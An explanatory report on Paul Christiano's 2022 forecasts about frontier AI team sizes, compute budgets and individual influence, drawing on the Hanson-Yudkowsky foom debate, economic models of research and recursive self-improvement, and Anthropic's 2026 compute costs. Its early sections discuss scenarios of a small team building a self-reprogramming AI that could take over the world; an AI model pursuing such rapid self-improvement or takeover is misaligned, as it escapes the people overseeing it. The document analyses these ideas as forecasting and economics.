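# Team sizes, compute budgets and individual influence in frontier AI: the trends and the five-year forecasts

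## The 2022 forecast and how to check it

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI systems at or near the best measured capability of their time, such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Building one takes people, ideas and a great deal of computing power ("compute"), and researchers disagree about which of these determines which developers lead. Ten gifted people could overtake a giant company if good ideas are decisive, but almost certainly not if compute and engineering labour are.

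In May 2022 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, listed what he expected on this question over the next five years. His list sits in a comment on the forum LessWrong, in the discussion under *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* by Jotto999 (2022). Four of its claims concern how people build AI:

1. Big models "will still be where it's at".
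2. Compute budgets and team sizes will continue to grow.
3. Improvements from cleverness will continue to shrink.
4. The influence of individual researchers "grows in absolute terms but continues to shrink in relative terms".

He also expected that AI tools would take about a year, rather than a week, to become twice as useful, and that AI contributions to AI research would resemble human ones in various ways.

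Jotto999 published the post on 20 May 2022. Another forum member replied to the same exchange about GPT-4, in March 2023 at the earliest, and said he was replying ten months later. That is consistent with the earlier comment having been written within weeks of the post.

### The older quarrel

Jotto999 wrote the post to criticize Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky had mocked the forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, without making forecasts there himself. He had also claimed that he fared better than Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in their old debate about "foom", the idea that an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. Christiano thought that claim was only partly right, and his list came out of the argument that followed.

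*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) presents both men's positions through their blog posts from late 2008 and the transcript of a June 2011 debate at the trading firm Jane Street.

At Jane Street, Yudkowsky described his scenario with a phrase he admitted to stealing, "a brain in a box in a basement". A programming team much like the AI teams of the day finds some deep new insights, combines them with other scientists' published research, and works in its basement until it has an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. The scenario depends on only a few insights being missing. Yudkowsky guessed about ten, and was sure the number was more than one and fewer than a thousand. When an audience member asked about secret government projects, he said they did not worry him much, because he did not think anyone would solve the problem by throwing "warm bodies" or "warm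 computers" at it. He trusted good methods, good choice of people, and the freedom to do speculative work.

Yudkowsky also expected a single winner because intelligence might have a threshold. He pointed out that dialling 90% of his phone number correctly does not connect you to 90% of him. Similarly, nearly finished projects might be worth little and the first finished one a great deal, much as humans far surpassed chimpanzees.

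Hanson had begun in 2008 with an imaginary company, UberTool, which keeps its inventions to itself and uses each improved tool to build better ones until it can "take over the world". He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan could work, then gave the closest real example he knew. Douglas Engelbart understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson did not think Engelbart had missed a key idea. He argued that besides a few big insights, most tools need thousands of small ones, which come from a large community of builders and users.

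In 2011 he made the same point with cities. Few people would move to a better-designed New York in the desert, because a city's value lies mostly in the many people already there doing many specific things. A lone team in a basement has the same handicap because it misses the improvements that other teams trade, whether deliberately or through staff who change employers. It would need some other advantage large enough to compensate. Yudkowsky replied that AI projects in 2011 mostly wrote their own code and borrowed little from one another, so they did not look like a trading economy.

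Hanson gave the basement scenario a small chance and thought somebody should work on it. He also described another case in which a first mover could pull far ahead. If engineers learned to copy a human brain into software when computers were already cheap, the first working copy could immediately be copied many times.

Christiano summed up the debate as being about whether a small group could quickly explode to take over the world. That is fair to the transcript, where Yudkowsky opened by asking whether "a very small nucleus" would control all the resources or a large part of civilisation would share in events. The "9 people" in Christiano's version are his own shorthand, since Yudkowsky gave no size for his basement team. The new list is further from the debate than Christiano's summary is. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how the arrival of very capable AI would play out, and neither was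 forecasting staff numbers over five years. Yudkowsky's picture also allows for big, expensive laboratories until one project crosses the threshold. Growing teams are therefore evidence against the belief that a few insights are the scarce ingredient, but much weaker evidence about whether a threshold exists.

Christiano called the prediction unsettled, though he thought the trend was clear. As he saw it, AI projects had reached the billion-dollar scale, many laboratories had roughly equally good approaches, and most of the difference between them came from how much each was willing to bet. He still judged Yudkowsky's view better than Hanson's on their 2008 disagreements overall.

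### Habryka's ten people

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, pushed Christiano to make a list. He recalled in Jotto999's thread that OpenAI had about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 for GPT-3. He guessed that nine well-chosen people from that group could have made 80% as much progress, because a few researchers contribute far more than the rest.

Christiano's answer gave even lower numbers. He said that far fewer than ten people had made GPT-2, and probably fewer than ten had made GPT-3, depending on how one counts work on shared infrastructure. His point was about the trend, though the numbers themselves seem to support Habryka. Current projects already took more than ten people, he said, and it was quickly becoming less plausible that ten could catch up.

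Habryka then argued from the history of software, where he thought it fairly common for a team of about ten to outperform one of more than a thousand. He read the story of DeepMind and OpenAI the same way. In his account, a ten-person team launched the most advanced AI project, even though other projects had over 500 employees in 2016 and a team that small might have seemed unable to catch up. It needed a few million dollars, which is not hard to find in the technology business. He granted that scale and engineering had mattered more than clever ideas in the preceding few years, but he expected that to change once AI started to speed up AI development. A team with exclusive access to a better version of Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, might outperform other software teams by a factor of three to five and use that advantage to build better AI. He thought small teams with AI tools would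 probably overtake large ones eventually.

The weak point is the word "exclusive", because Christiano observed that companies were selling such tools as products instead of keeping them for themselves. To him, this looked like Hanson's world of shared improvements. He thought ten founders could do very well, but would usually have hired a great many people before they made their most impressive systems. He then asked for predictions about the next five years, gave his own list, and offered to put numbers on any item that Habryka wanted to dispute. Habryka called this fair and said he would try to find good ways to make the disagreement measurable, but neither man went on to put numbers on the list.

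Zack M. Davis, another member of the forum, counted 290 people on OpenAI's page of GPT-4 contributors after removing duplicate names. He warned that some of them worked in areas such as product management and law, and that one might want to exclude them. Habryka accepted the count as "definitely counterevidence", but noted that he had always expected huge teams to keep contributing as well. He had moved away from his hypothesis over the previous year or so. He still believed that many small groups would stay less than twelve months behind the frontier, and that coding tools had only just reached the point where a well-organised small team might plausibly destroy a large incumbent.

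The list of 290 names is some evidence against Habryka's prediction that ten-person teams would keep pushing the frontier forward, because it shows that a large team built the best model of early 2023. But the list includes lawyers, so it overstates how many people shaped the model, and it doesn't prove that a small team would have failed.

### How a model gets built

The argument keeps running together things that are easier to judge apart. Suppose a company wants a chatbot that can explain a tax letter or plan a week of meals, and spends $100 million on computing in a year. (The figures are invented.)

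A researcher thinks the model would learn faster if it saw easy texts before hard ones. To test this, she trains a few dozen small models, some with the change and some without. Most ideas fail at this stage, and many that work in small models stop working in bigger ones, so the company runs a lot of experiments, which cost $50 million in total. It then settles on a recipe and spends $10 million on the final training run, in which thousands of chips work for weeks or months on the one model that customers will use. Serving the model after its release costs another $40 million over the year, because every question, such as one about a tax letter, takes a little computing to answer.

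The whole $100 million is the company's *compute budget*, and the $60 million for experiments and training is its *research compute*. *Training compute* covers only the operations used to train the finished model. Engineers count it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition. A company can use little compute on its final training run and still use a lot on research. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, used much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI also makes a point relevant to Hanson's argument about leaks. Even a company that knew immediately how to copy a rival's new method would still need its own training run, of perhaps three months, and the rival would keep advancing in that time.

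If the researcher's idea works, the company can reach the same quality next year with less training compute. That saving is called *algorithmic progress*, whether it comes from better methods or better data. *Returns to cleverness* is a broader term for any improvement that comes from new ideas rather than from more compute, data or staff.

Measuring team size also requires two counts. *Contributors* are the people a developer names in a model's report or credits, like Davis's 290. *Headcount* is everyone on the permanent payroll, including sales and support. A company can double its headcount by hiring salespeople without adding to the number of researchers who build its next model.

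Christiano's fourth claim is consistent, though it sounds contradictory, as an example with figures shows. Suppose the researcher's idea saves 2% of the cost of a final run. In a team of ten with a $10 million run, she saves $200,000 and is one-tenth of the team. Some years later, the run costs $1 billion, the team has 500 members, and an equally good idea saves $20 million. Her *absolute influence*, the difference her work makes to the outcome, has grown a hundredfold. But her *relative influence*, her share of all the influence on the outcome, has fallen from a tenth to a five-hundredth if everyone counts equally. In practice people don't count equally, and if Habryka is right that a few contribute far more than the rest, the average share is a poor guide to the influence of the people at the top.

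Whether the company could make up for losing half its chips by hiring depends on what economists call the *elasticity of substitution*, a number that is high when one input easily replaces another and low when it does not. The researcher may also soon hand her experiments to a *coding agent*, an AI system that writes and runs code over many steps towards a goal she has given it. Habryka's revised hope for small teams is based largely on such tools.

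### What a checkable forecast needs

All this took place under the post *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, in which Jotto999 sets four requirements for anyone who wants credit as a forecaster. They must register their forecasts in advance and word them clearly enough that people will agree afterwards whether the event happened. They must also attach probabilities, so that others can check whether the things they called 80% likely happened about 80% of the time, and make enough forecasts to rule out luck and cherry-picking.

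Christiano's list passes the first test because it has been public since 2022. It does badly on the others because it has no probabilities or thresholds, and its claims depend on one another. Budgets, teams and big models all grow together if investors keep paying for scale, so several correct claims may amount to little more than one correct guess about funding.

Christiano had already made a forecast with a clear event, deadline and probabilities. He and Yudkowsky had bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which they gave probabilities of 8% and 16% respectively. But questions that are easy to settle tend to differ from the ones people care about. Christiano said the bet was hard to arrive at, and he expected the result to be mostly noise as evidence about their real disagreement.

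"Team sizes continue to grow" has the opposite problem, because it is close to what people care about but almost impossible to settle as worded. It sets no threshold, so one extra name would be enough to make it true. Even a tenfold threshold would have given different results depending on whose count was used. In the thread, Habryka's 60 people for GPT-3 and Davis's 290 for GPT-4 make growth of a little under fivefold, while Christiano's "fewer than ten" for GPT-3 makes it more than 29-fold. The counts differ partly because Habryka was recalling a company's staff, Christiano was estimating the people who did the work, and Davis was counting names on a web page.

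A usable version therefore needs a *resolution criterion*, which states the source, date and threshold used to decide whether the forecast came true. For example, a forecaster could predict that by a given day at least three of the five leading developers will have published a contributor list twice as long as their last one. "Leading" also needs a source, which could be the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, Epoch AI's combination of many benchmarks into a single score for each model. The forecaster should also say how to judge the forecast if developers stop publishing such lists, which they are free to do.

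The other claims need the same treatment.

| Claim | What one could count | Where readings differ |
|---|---|---|
| Big models still matter most | Training compute of the best-scoring models against that of smaller rivals | "Big" can mean training compute or the quantity of numbers a model stores |
| Compute budgets grow | Yearly spending, or yearly FLOP | Cheaper chips raise FLOP at constant spending; serving can grow while research compute stalls |
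| Team sizes grow | Contributors per model, or headcount | Credits may include lawyers and product managers; headcount includes sales |
| Cleverness brings less | Algorithmic progress per year, or per researcher | The yearly total can hold steady while each researcher adds less |
| Individuals gain absolute and lose relative influence | Pay, the effects of departures, shares of credit or of votes | No agreed unit; averages hide the people at the top |

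The phrase "continue to shrink" in the third and fourth claims also implies that the gains from cleverness and the individual's share of influence were already shrinking in May 2022. Anyone who doubts that has to check whether they were shrinking then, as well as whether they have shrunk since.

A clear forecast can also earn its author little credit. In the same thread, a commenter, artifex, told Yudkowsky that he deserved no special credit for a correct prediction that most Metaculus forecasters would have made too. That applies to part of Christiano's list. Habryka also expected huge teams to keep contributing, so Christiano's claim about team sizes can come true in full without settling their disagreement, which is about whether and when a team of about ten will build a frontier model.

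Any verdict on the list therefore depends on how someone else interprets it afterwards, and a fair verdict has to show where a different interpretation would change the result. Christiano's forecast covers May 2022 to May 2027. A judgement in December 2026 comes 55 months in, with five left, which is late enough to see the trends but too early to rule out a surprise. The same claims can then be tested again from December 2026 to December 2031, with sources, units and thresholds fixed in advance.

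## What economic models say about compute, staff and ideas

Christiano's four claims are all about how a developer turns staff and compute into better ways of building models. Economists have studied the same kind of process in farming, medicine and computer chips, and have a standard formula for it. The formula shows which claims tend to come true together and what "shrinking" returns could mean.

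### Why steady progress takes more and more researchers

In the simplest model, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the number of researchers. If 100 plant breeders raise wheat yields by 2% this year, the same number can do so every year, and 200 could raise them by 4%. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) tested this rule on crops, medicine, chips, individual firms and the whole American economy. The rule failed almost everywhere, because research effort rose a great deal and growth rates did not.

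A fuller version adds two exponents (the sign ^ means "to the power of"):

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the existing stock of knowledge, S is the number of researchers, and α is a constant for the baseline productivity of research. For AI, A can stand for algorithmic efficiency, the performance a developer gets from a given amount of training compute.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much researchers duplicate one another's work. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. Below 1, some of their work overlaps, which economists call "stepping on toes". At λ = 3/4, doubling the number of researchers raises progress by only 68%. Bloom and colleagues mention that λ could exceed 1 if researchers make one another more productive. Hanson's argument about cities is in effect a claim that λ is high.

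The exponent β (beta) describes diminishing returns. If it is positive, each gain makes the next one harder, so a team of fixed size makes a smaller percentage gain every year. With λ = 1, each time A doubles, maintaining the same growth rate takes 2^β times as many researchers. That is 15% more researchers at β = 0.2 and more than ten times as many at β = 3.4. Progress holds steady only if staff keep growing, and its rate is then λ times the growth rate of staff, divided by β.

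Computer chips are the best-known example. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a steady growth rate of 35% a year. To measure the research effort, Bloom and colleagues divided the research spending of some 40 chip and equipment companies by the wages of skilled workers. By 2014, the industry needed 18 times as many researchers as in 1971 to achieve the same doubling. The gain per researcher fell by 6.8% a year, faster than in the economy as a whole.

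The estimates of β suggest that ideas about chips were running out relatively slowly. Chips have a β of 0.2, the lowest positive value in the study, compared with 3.4 for the whole economy. The gain per chip researcher still fell quickly, because better chips were worth so much to companies that they kept hiring. This matters for Christiano's third claim, because if AI laboratories multiply their staff every year, the percentage gain per researcher can collapse even though good ideas remain fairly easy to find.

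Whether ideas are getting harder to find also depends on how they are counted. Bloom and colleagues count an idea as a fixed percentage improvement, and they say a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asked why exponential growth should be the benchmark. That objection is weaker for AI, where percentages are the natural unit because a method that cuts training costs by 2% saves more money on a bigger run.

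### Adding compute as a second input

Wheat breeders need land and chip designers need laboratories, but the formula above counts only researchers. For AI that leaves out the larger part of the argument. Economists deal with it by replacing S with research effort F, which combines research compute K and research labour L:

F = (γ × K^r + (1 − γ) × L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ (gamma) sets how much compute counts relative to labour, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between them. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a laboratory with plenty of one can manage with little of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits output. When σ equals 1, the formula reduces to K^γ × L^(1−γ).

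Suppose a laboratory gets ten times as much research compute and hires nobody. Compute and staff both start at 1 and have equal weight, so research effort also starts at 1. With σ = 0.5, effort rises to 1.8. Even a thousandfold increase in compute would leave it just under 2, because the same few people have to devise the experiments and interpret the results. With σ = 2, effort rises to 4.3 with ten times the compute and to about 266 with a thousand times. If λ is 1, the pace of algorithmic progress at first rises by the same factors.

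The results are the same with the inputs swapped, so a laboratory with ten times the staff and no extra chips would also reach 1.8 or 4.3, depending on σ. Christiano doubts that ten people could catch up and Habryka hopes that they might, and their disagreement is therefore partly about σ.

### What the laboratories' spending reveals

Laboratories do not publish σ, but Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to infer it from how companies respond to prices. A company that wants to keep costs down uses more of whatever gets cheaper. If wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute, and the company responds by using 20% more compute per employee, σ is about 2. Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how compute per employee moved with the ratio of wages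 to compute prices.

With raw research compute as the input, they got a σ of 2.58, which means that compute and labour replace each other easily.

They also tried a version in which the input is the number of experiments near the size of a frontier model. Many methods stop working in bigger models, so useful experiments have to grow with frontier models. Dividing research compute by training compute gives a rough count of how many such experiments a company can run. This version gave a σ of −0.10. σ can't be negative in the formula, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

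The same spending can suggest that compute and staff are substitutes or that they are complements, depending on how compute is measured. Companies moved money from wages to compute over the decade. The price of a FLOP was falling fast, so by that measure they were moving towards the input that was getting cheaper, as companies do when inputs are substitutes. But the price of a frontier-sized experiment was rising, because models grew faster than the price of a FLOP fell. By that measure, companies were spending a growing share of their money on something that was getting more expensive, probably because they couldn't do without it, which suggests complements.

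The version with experiments is closer to how laboratories work, but its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu had only a news report on OpenAI's 2024 spending, which put research compute at a third of training compute. They applied that ratio to every company in every year. This fixes the number of frontier experiments by assumption, so the data cannot show what a company does when it can run more of them. They warn that the estimate from this version in particular could be badly wrong.

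The raw-compute estimate is also less certain than it looks. The headcounts include sales and support staff, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. Starting the sample in 2020 lowers the estimate to 1.49. Another way of calculating compute prices lowers it to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements. Whitfill and Wu nevertheless describe all their checks as giving similar results. By September 2026, however, they were calling the findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, written with Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026).

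### When better models help to build better models

Habryka's case for small teams relies on AI systems doing part of the research, so labour grows whenever the models improve. Whitfill and Wu model this by adding AI researchers to the human ones. The number of AI researchers depends on algorithmic efficiency and on the compute the company sets aside to run them.

If σ is below 1, these AI researchers soon run out of experiments to perform. Progress could then accelerate without limit only if β were negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as knowledge grows, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, progress could accelerate without limit as long as λ exceeds β. With λ at 1, a β as low as the one for chips would meet this condition, but a β as high as the one for the whole economy would not.

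Neither case helps a team of ten with little money, because AI researchers also need chips. The model leaves room for a small team with a lot of compute, but not for talented people working without it.

Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of the whole feedback loop, so they don't need to know σ. In this loop, better algorithms make more capable models, which add to research effort, which produces better algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%, and the strength of the loop is the product of these elasticities. If the product exceeds 1, progress speeds up even with no new staff or chips, which they call a "self-sustaining acceleration".

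Their first estimate is simple enough to follow by hand:

- **From effort to algorithms:** research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both grown about threefold a year, so this link is about 1.
- **From algorithms to capability:** tripling the efficiency adds about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which makes the link 6.5 in the paper's units.
- **From capability to effort:** the remaining link must then exceed 1/6.5, or 0.15. Each extra point on the index has to make research at least 15% more productive.

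Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, scores one point above its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching to Opus 4.8 would have to raise Anthropic's research output by 15%. The paper's rough estimate is 9%, which comes from spreading the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey over the 16 points between Opus 4.8 and a model from February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

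That conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues assume a threefold improvement a year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold. At tenfold, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, which the 9% would exceed. In a July 2026 note for METR, which evaluates AI systems, two of the co-authors described the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. They were least certain about how better models affect the rate of algorithmic progress.

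A loop can also start strongly and then weaken. Suppose training involves two processes that cost $5 million each, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Once that process is nearly free, the total has fallen from $10 million to about $5 million, and further improvements to it barely matter. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, start from the common complaint that AI agents pick only the low-hanging fruit, and compare an agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a set of complementary tasks, some of which only humans can do. Better technology shrinks the set of human-only tasks, but as long as any remain, the people doing them can hold up everything else.

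A slower loop runs through money, and it is the most direct economic reason to expect Christiano's second claim to hold. More capable models bring in revenue and investment, which the developer spends on chips, data and staff. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investors, more than customers, have been paying for the laboratories' expansion. Budgets can therefore grow for years before the revenue arrives, but they can also stop growing if investors lose patience.

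A variant of the model in the paper's appendix gives some support to the first claim, that big models still matter most. Past improvements in algorithms seem to have helped large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either compute or algorithmic efficiency, whichever is smaller. A developer with 100 units of compute would then gain from better algorithms until efficiency reached 100, and after that would gain nothing without more compute. The real effect is presumably weaker, but even a weak version means that a clever idea helps most when applied to the largest model.

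### One researcher in a growing laboratory

Compute is one possible way to measure the absolute and relative influence in the fourth claim. Suppose ten people share $10 million of compute equally, and some years later 1,000 people share $10 billion equally. The amount each person directs has risen tenfold, from $1 million to $10 million, while each person's share of the total has fallen from 10% to 0.1%, with no change in anyone's research ability.

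The example assumes equal shares and overstates the researcher's influence by measuring it in dollars of compute. The formula for research effort gives smaller gains. If the price of compute stays the same and the two inputs again start out equally important, one more researcher adds 3.3 times as much effort as before with σ = 0.5, and 2.1 times as much with σ = 2. Duplicated work can eliminate these gains. With λ = 3/4, an extra researcher adds about a tenth less to the pace of progress than before if σ = 0.5, and less than half as much if σ = 2. Diminishing returns reduce that contribution further.

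So whether the absolute half of the claim is true depends on the unit. One person's contribution to the percentage rate of progress may well fall as the laboratory grows, but its value in money probably rises, because the same percentage saving is worth more on a larger budget. Christiano's wording doesn't make clear which unit he meant.

The conclusion about relative influence depends less on σ. Suppose the company paid for every researcher and every chip according to what the last one added. Staff would receive half the money at the start. After the expansion, they would receive 91% if σ = 0.5, because people would then be the scarce input, or 24% if σ = 2. In both cases, the average person's share would fall from 5% to below 0.1%, because the staff's money would be split among 1,000 people.

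Some researchers are better than others, though. Sherwin Rosen's *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) explains how small differences in talent can lead to very large differences in pay when two conditions hold. Quantity must be a poor substitute for quality, as when several mediocre singers can't replace one great one. One person's work must also be able to reach a huge market at little extra cost, as a recording does.

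Frontier AI seems to fit both conditions. A training method costs about the same to invent whether the company uses it on a small model or a large one. If one researcher's ideas would save 2% of the compute budget and another's would save 1.9%, the difference is worth $10,000 on a budget of $10 million and $10 million on a budget of $10 billion. A company with the larger budget could rationally pay millions more for a slightly better researcher, which is one possible explanation for the pay offers AI companies have made.

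The same example shows why high pay is weak evidence of great influence. If the better researcher leaves and the other takes over, the company loses 0.1% of its budget, not 2%. Superstar pay reflects market size as well as talent. To keep the 10% share of influence that each of the original ten had, a member of the 1,000-person team would need a hundred times the average member's influence. Someone who chooses which model to train might have that much, but a slightly better experimenter probably doesn't.

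### Why teams grow, and what small ones are good at

Research teams have grown partly because there is more money and partly because there is more to know. Benjamin Jones, in *The Burden of Knowledge and the Death of the Renaissance Man* (2009), argued that people must learn more and more before they can add anything new. According to Bloom and colleagues' summary, he found that the age at which inventors got their first patent was rising and that research teams were growing. Researchers can respond by studying for longer or by specialising, and specialists need colleagues with other expertise.

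*The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (2007), by Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi, found the same trend well beyond inventors, using 19.9 million papers over five decades and 2.1 million patents. Teams were replacing single authors in nearly every field, and their work was cited more often than solo work, by a margin that widened over time.

This supports the direction of Christiano's claim about teams, but it can't explain the speed of the growth. The average number of authors on a paper nearly doubled over about 45 years. Total staff at frontier laboratories doubled or tripled every year between 2023 and 2025, according to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues. The knowledge a researcher has to master surely did not grow that fast. Money and the work of running ever larger experiments must account for most of the hiring.

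Habryka could cite *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), in which Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They counted a paper as disruptive if later papers cited it without citing the work it was built on, and as developing if later papers cited both. For example, if 60 later papers cite only the new work, 20 cite it together with its sources, and 20 cite only the sources, its disruption score is (60 − 20) / 100, or 0.4. Smaller teams scored higher. Much of the difference remained when the same people moved between small and large teams, so it wasn't simply due to unusual people preferring small groups.

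Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli pointed out in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2024) that reference lists have been getting longer, which skews the measure. A later paper with a long list is more likely to cite both a work and its sources, which pushes the work's score towards zero however disruptive the work was. Teams grew over the same decades, so changing citation habits could explain part of the link between team size and disruption.

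Even if the finding is right, it fits Christiano's view about as well as Habryka's. Habryka's prediction was about a leading product, which is a different achievement from a disruptive paper. Small groups may well originate a large share of new methods while only large, rich laboratories can turn them into frontier models.

### Where the models disagree

None of these models was built to test Christiano's list, and several are silent on parts of it.

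| Model | Big models | Budgets and teams | Returns to cleverness | Individual influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns (β above 0) | No prediction | Effort must grow to hold a steady pace | Shrink per researcher; the yearly total may hold | Smaller percentage contribution each |
| Compute and staff as complements | Favoured if tests must be near frontier size | Must grow together | Stall when either input stalls | Staff as a group gain if compute outgrows them |
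| Compute and staff as substitutes | No prediction | Compute can grow without staff | Can continue on scarce compute | Staff as a group lose if compute outgrows them |
| Feedback loops | Favoured if new methods work best at scale | Budgets follow revenue and investment | Can grow if the loop exceeds 1 | Depends on who directs the AI researchers |
| Superstars | No prediction | No prediction | A small edge is worth more on a larger budget | A few people may keep a large share |
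| Burden of knowledge | No prediction | Teams grow | More learning before each advance | Smaller share each |

The models' predictions conflict most over team size. The burden of knowledge and a low σ both imply that laboratories must keep hiring as their budgets rise. A high σ, or AI that takes over most research tasks, would let budgets grow while teams stay the same size or shrink, so Christiano's second claim would hold for budgets but not for teams. The predictions also conflict over cleverness, since diminishing returns point to smaller gains per researcher and a strong enough feedback loop points to larger ones.

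Much of this depends on σ. The best way to measure it would be to give research teams random amounts of staff and compute and see what they achieve, but that would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But in the example with equal weights, doubling compute alone raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if it is 2, and a manager's guess is unlikely to be precise enough to tell these apart.

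## How fast compute budgets have grown, from company accounts and chip records

Anthropic's compute costs nearly quadrupled in a year, according to the accounts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It filed the statement on 26 October 2026 as the prospectus that a company must publish in the United States before selling shares to the public. Economists who model AI research need to know how much compute a developer uses, and for years they had to rely on leaks and news reports. Hindustan Times, in *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*, called the accounts the clearest view yet of how AI developers pay for their models.

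### Four amounts with similar names

Machine-learning researchers often use "compute budget" to mean the training compute of one model, while an accountant would use it to mean everything a developer spends on computing in a year. Research compute falls between the two in scope.

Newspapers often report a fourth amount, capital spending on data centres, which is far larger and mostly spent by other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, as Epoch AI explains in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent most of it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

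When cloud companies' capital spending jumps, laboratories' compute budgets rise later and more gradually. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Suppose a cloud company builds one and rents it to a laboratory at cost for five years. The cloud company records $38 billion of capital spending, most of it before the laboratory starts using the data centre. The laboratory then records about $8.5 billion a year, a fifth of the upfront cost plus the annual running costs.

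Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion on capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*. These companies also need chips for advertising, search and cloud customers other than frontier labs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concluded that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI.

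Christiano mentioned compute budgets together with team sizes, in an argument about what it takes to run a competitive project. The yearly budget fits that context best, and research compute fits it nearly as well. It is also defensible to read the claim as referring to the size of one training run, given how researchers use the phrase. Capital spending fits poorly because it mostly reflects investment by the companies that rent computing capacity to the laboratories.

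### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were $8.95 billion for January to June 2026, up from $2.33 billion in the same months of 2025. Hindustan Times and Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, both reported these figures from the prospectus. Anthropic later amended the filing to add the third quarter, in which it spent another $9.86 billion. The nine-month total was $18.81 billion, up from $4.38 billion a year earlier, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies.

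The totals and ratios that Anthropic disclosed are enough to work out its compute costs for each quarter. In the second quarter of 2026, revenue was $11.6 billion, or 2.08 times compute costs, so those costs were about $5.6 billion. Subtracting that from the first-half total leaves $3.4 billion for the first quarter. Second-quarter compute costs had risen by 300% in a year, so they must have been about $1.4 billion in the second quarter of 2025. The figure for the last quarter of 2025 is the full-year cost of $7.33 billion, given in *Anthropic's IPO filings* (Reuters, via Business Standard), minus the cost for the first nine months.

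| Quarter | Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs | Multiple of the same quarter a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.9 billion | |
| Q2 2025 | $1.4 billion | |
| Q3 2025 | $2.0 billion | |
| Q4 2025 | $2.9 billion | |
| Q1 2026 | $3.4 billion | 3.6 |
| Q2 2026 | $5.6 billion | 4.0 |
| Q3 2026 | $9.9 billion | 4.8 |

Growth in compute budgets sped up during 2026, but part of the third-quarter rise came from higher prices. Anthropic had more customers than it could serve and bought $5 billion of computing capacity on short contracts. It described this capacity as significantly more expensive than capacity under its multi-year agreements, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. Anthropic blamed the short contracts for most of its swing from an operating profit to a loss that quarter.

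The size of the premium affects how to read the table. If short contracts cost 50% more for the same chips (an invented figure), the $5 billion would have bought what $3.3 billion buys under a long contract. At constant prices, Anthropic's costs would then have grown 4.0-fold instead of 4.8-fold, assuming it bought nothing on short contracts a year earlier.

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026), by Josh You of Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is a 91-fold increase from the middle of 2023 to the middle of that quarter. Steady growth between those dates would be 4.2-fold a year, consistent with the title.

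The "4x" trend is an average, though, and growth varied from year to year. Business Standard's report describes the 2025 figure as a threefold increase on 2024, which implies about $2.4 billion in 2024 and growth of more than fivefold, from a small base, in the year before that. If Anthropic spends no more in the last quarter of 2026 than in the third, its 2026 total will be $28.7 billion, or 3.9 times the 2025 total.

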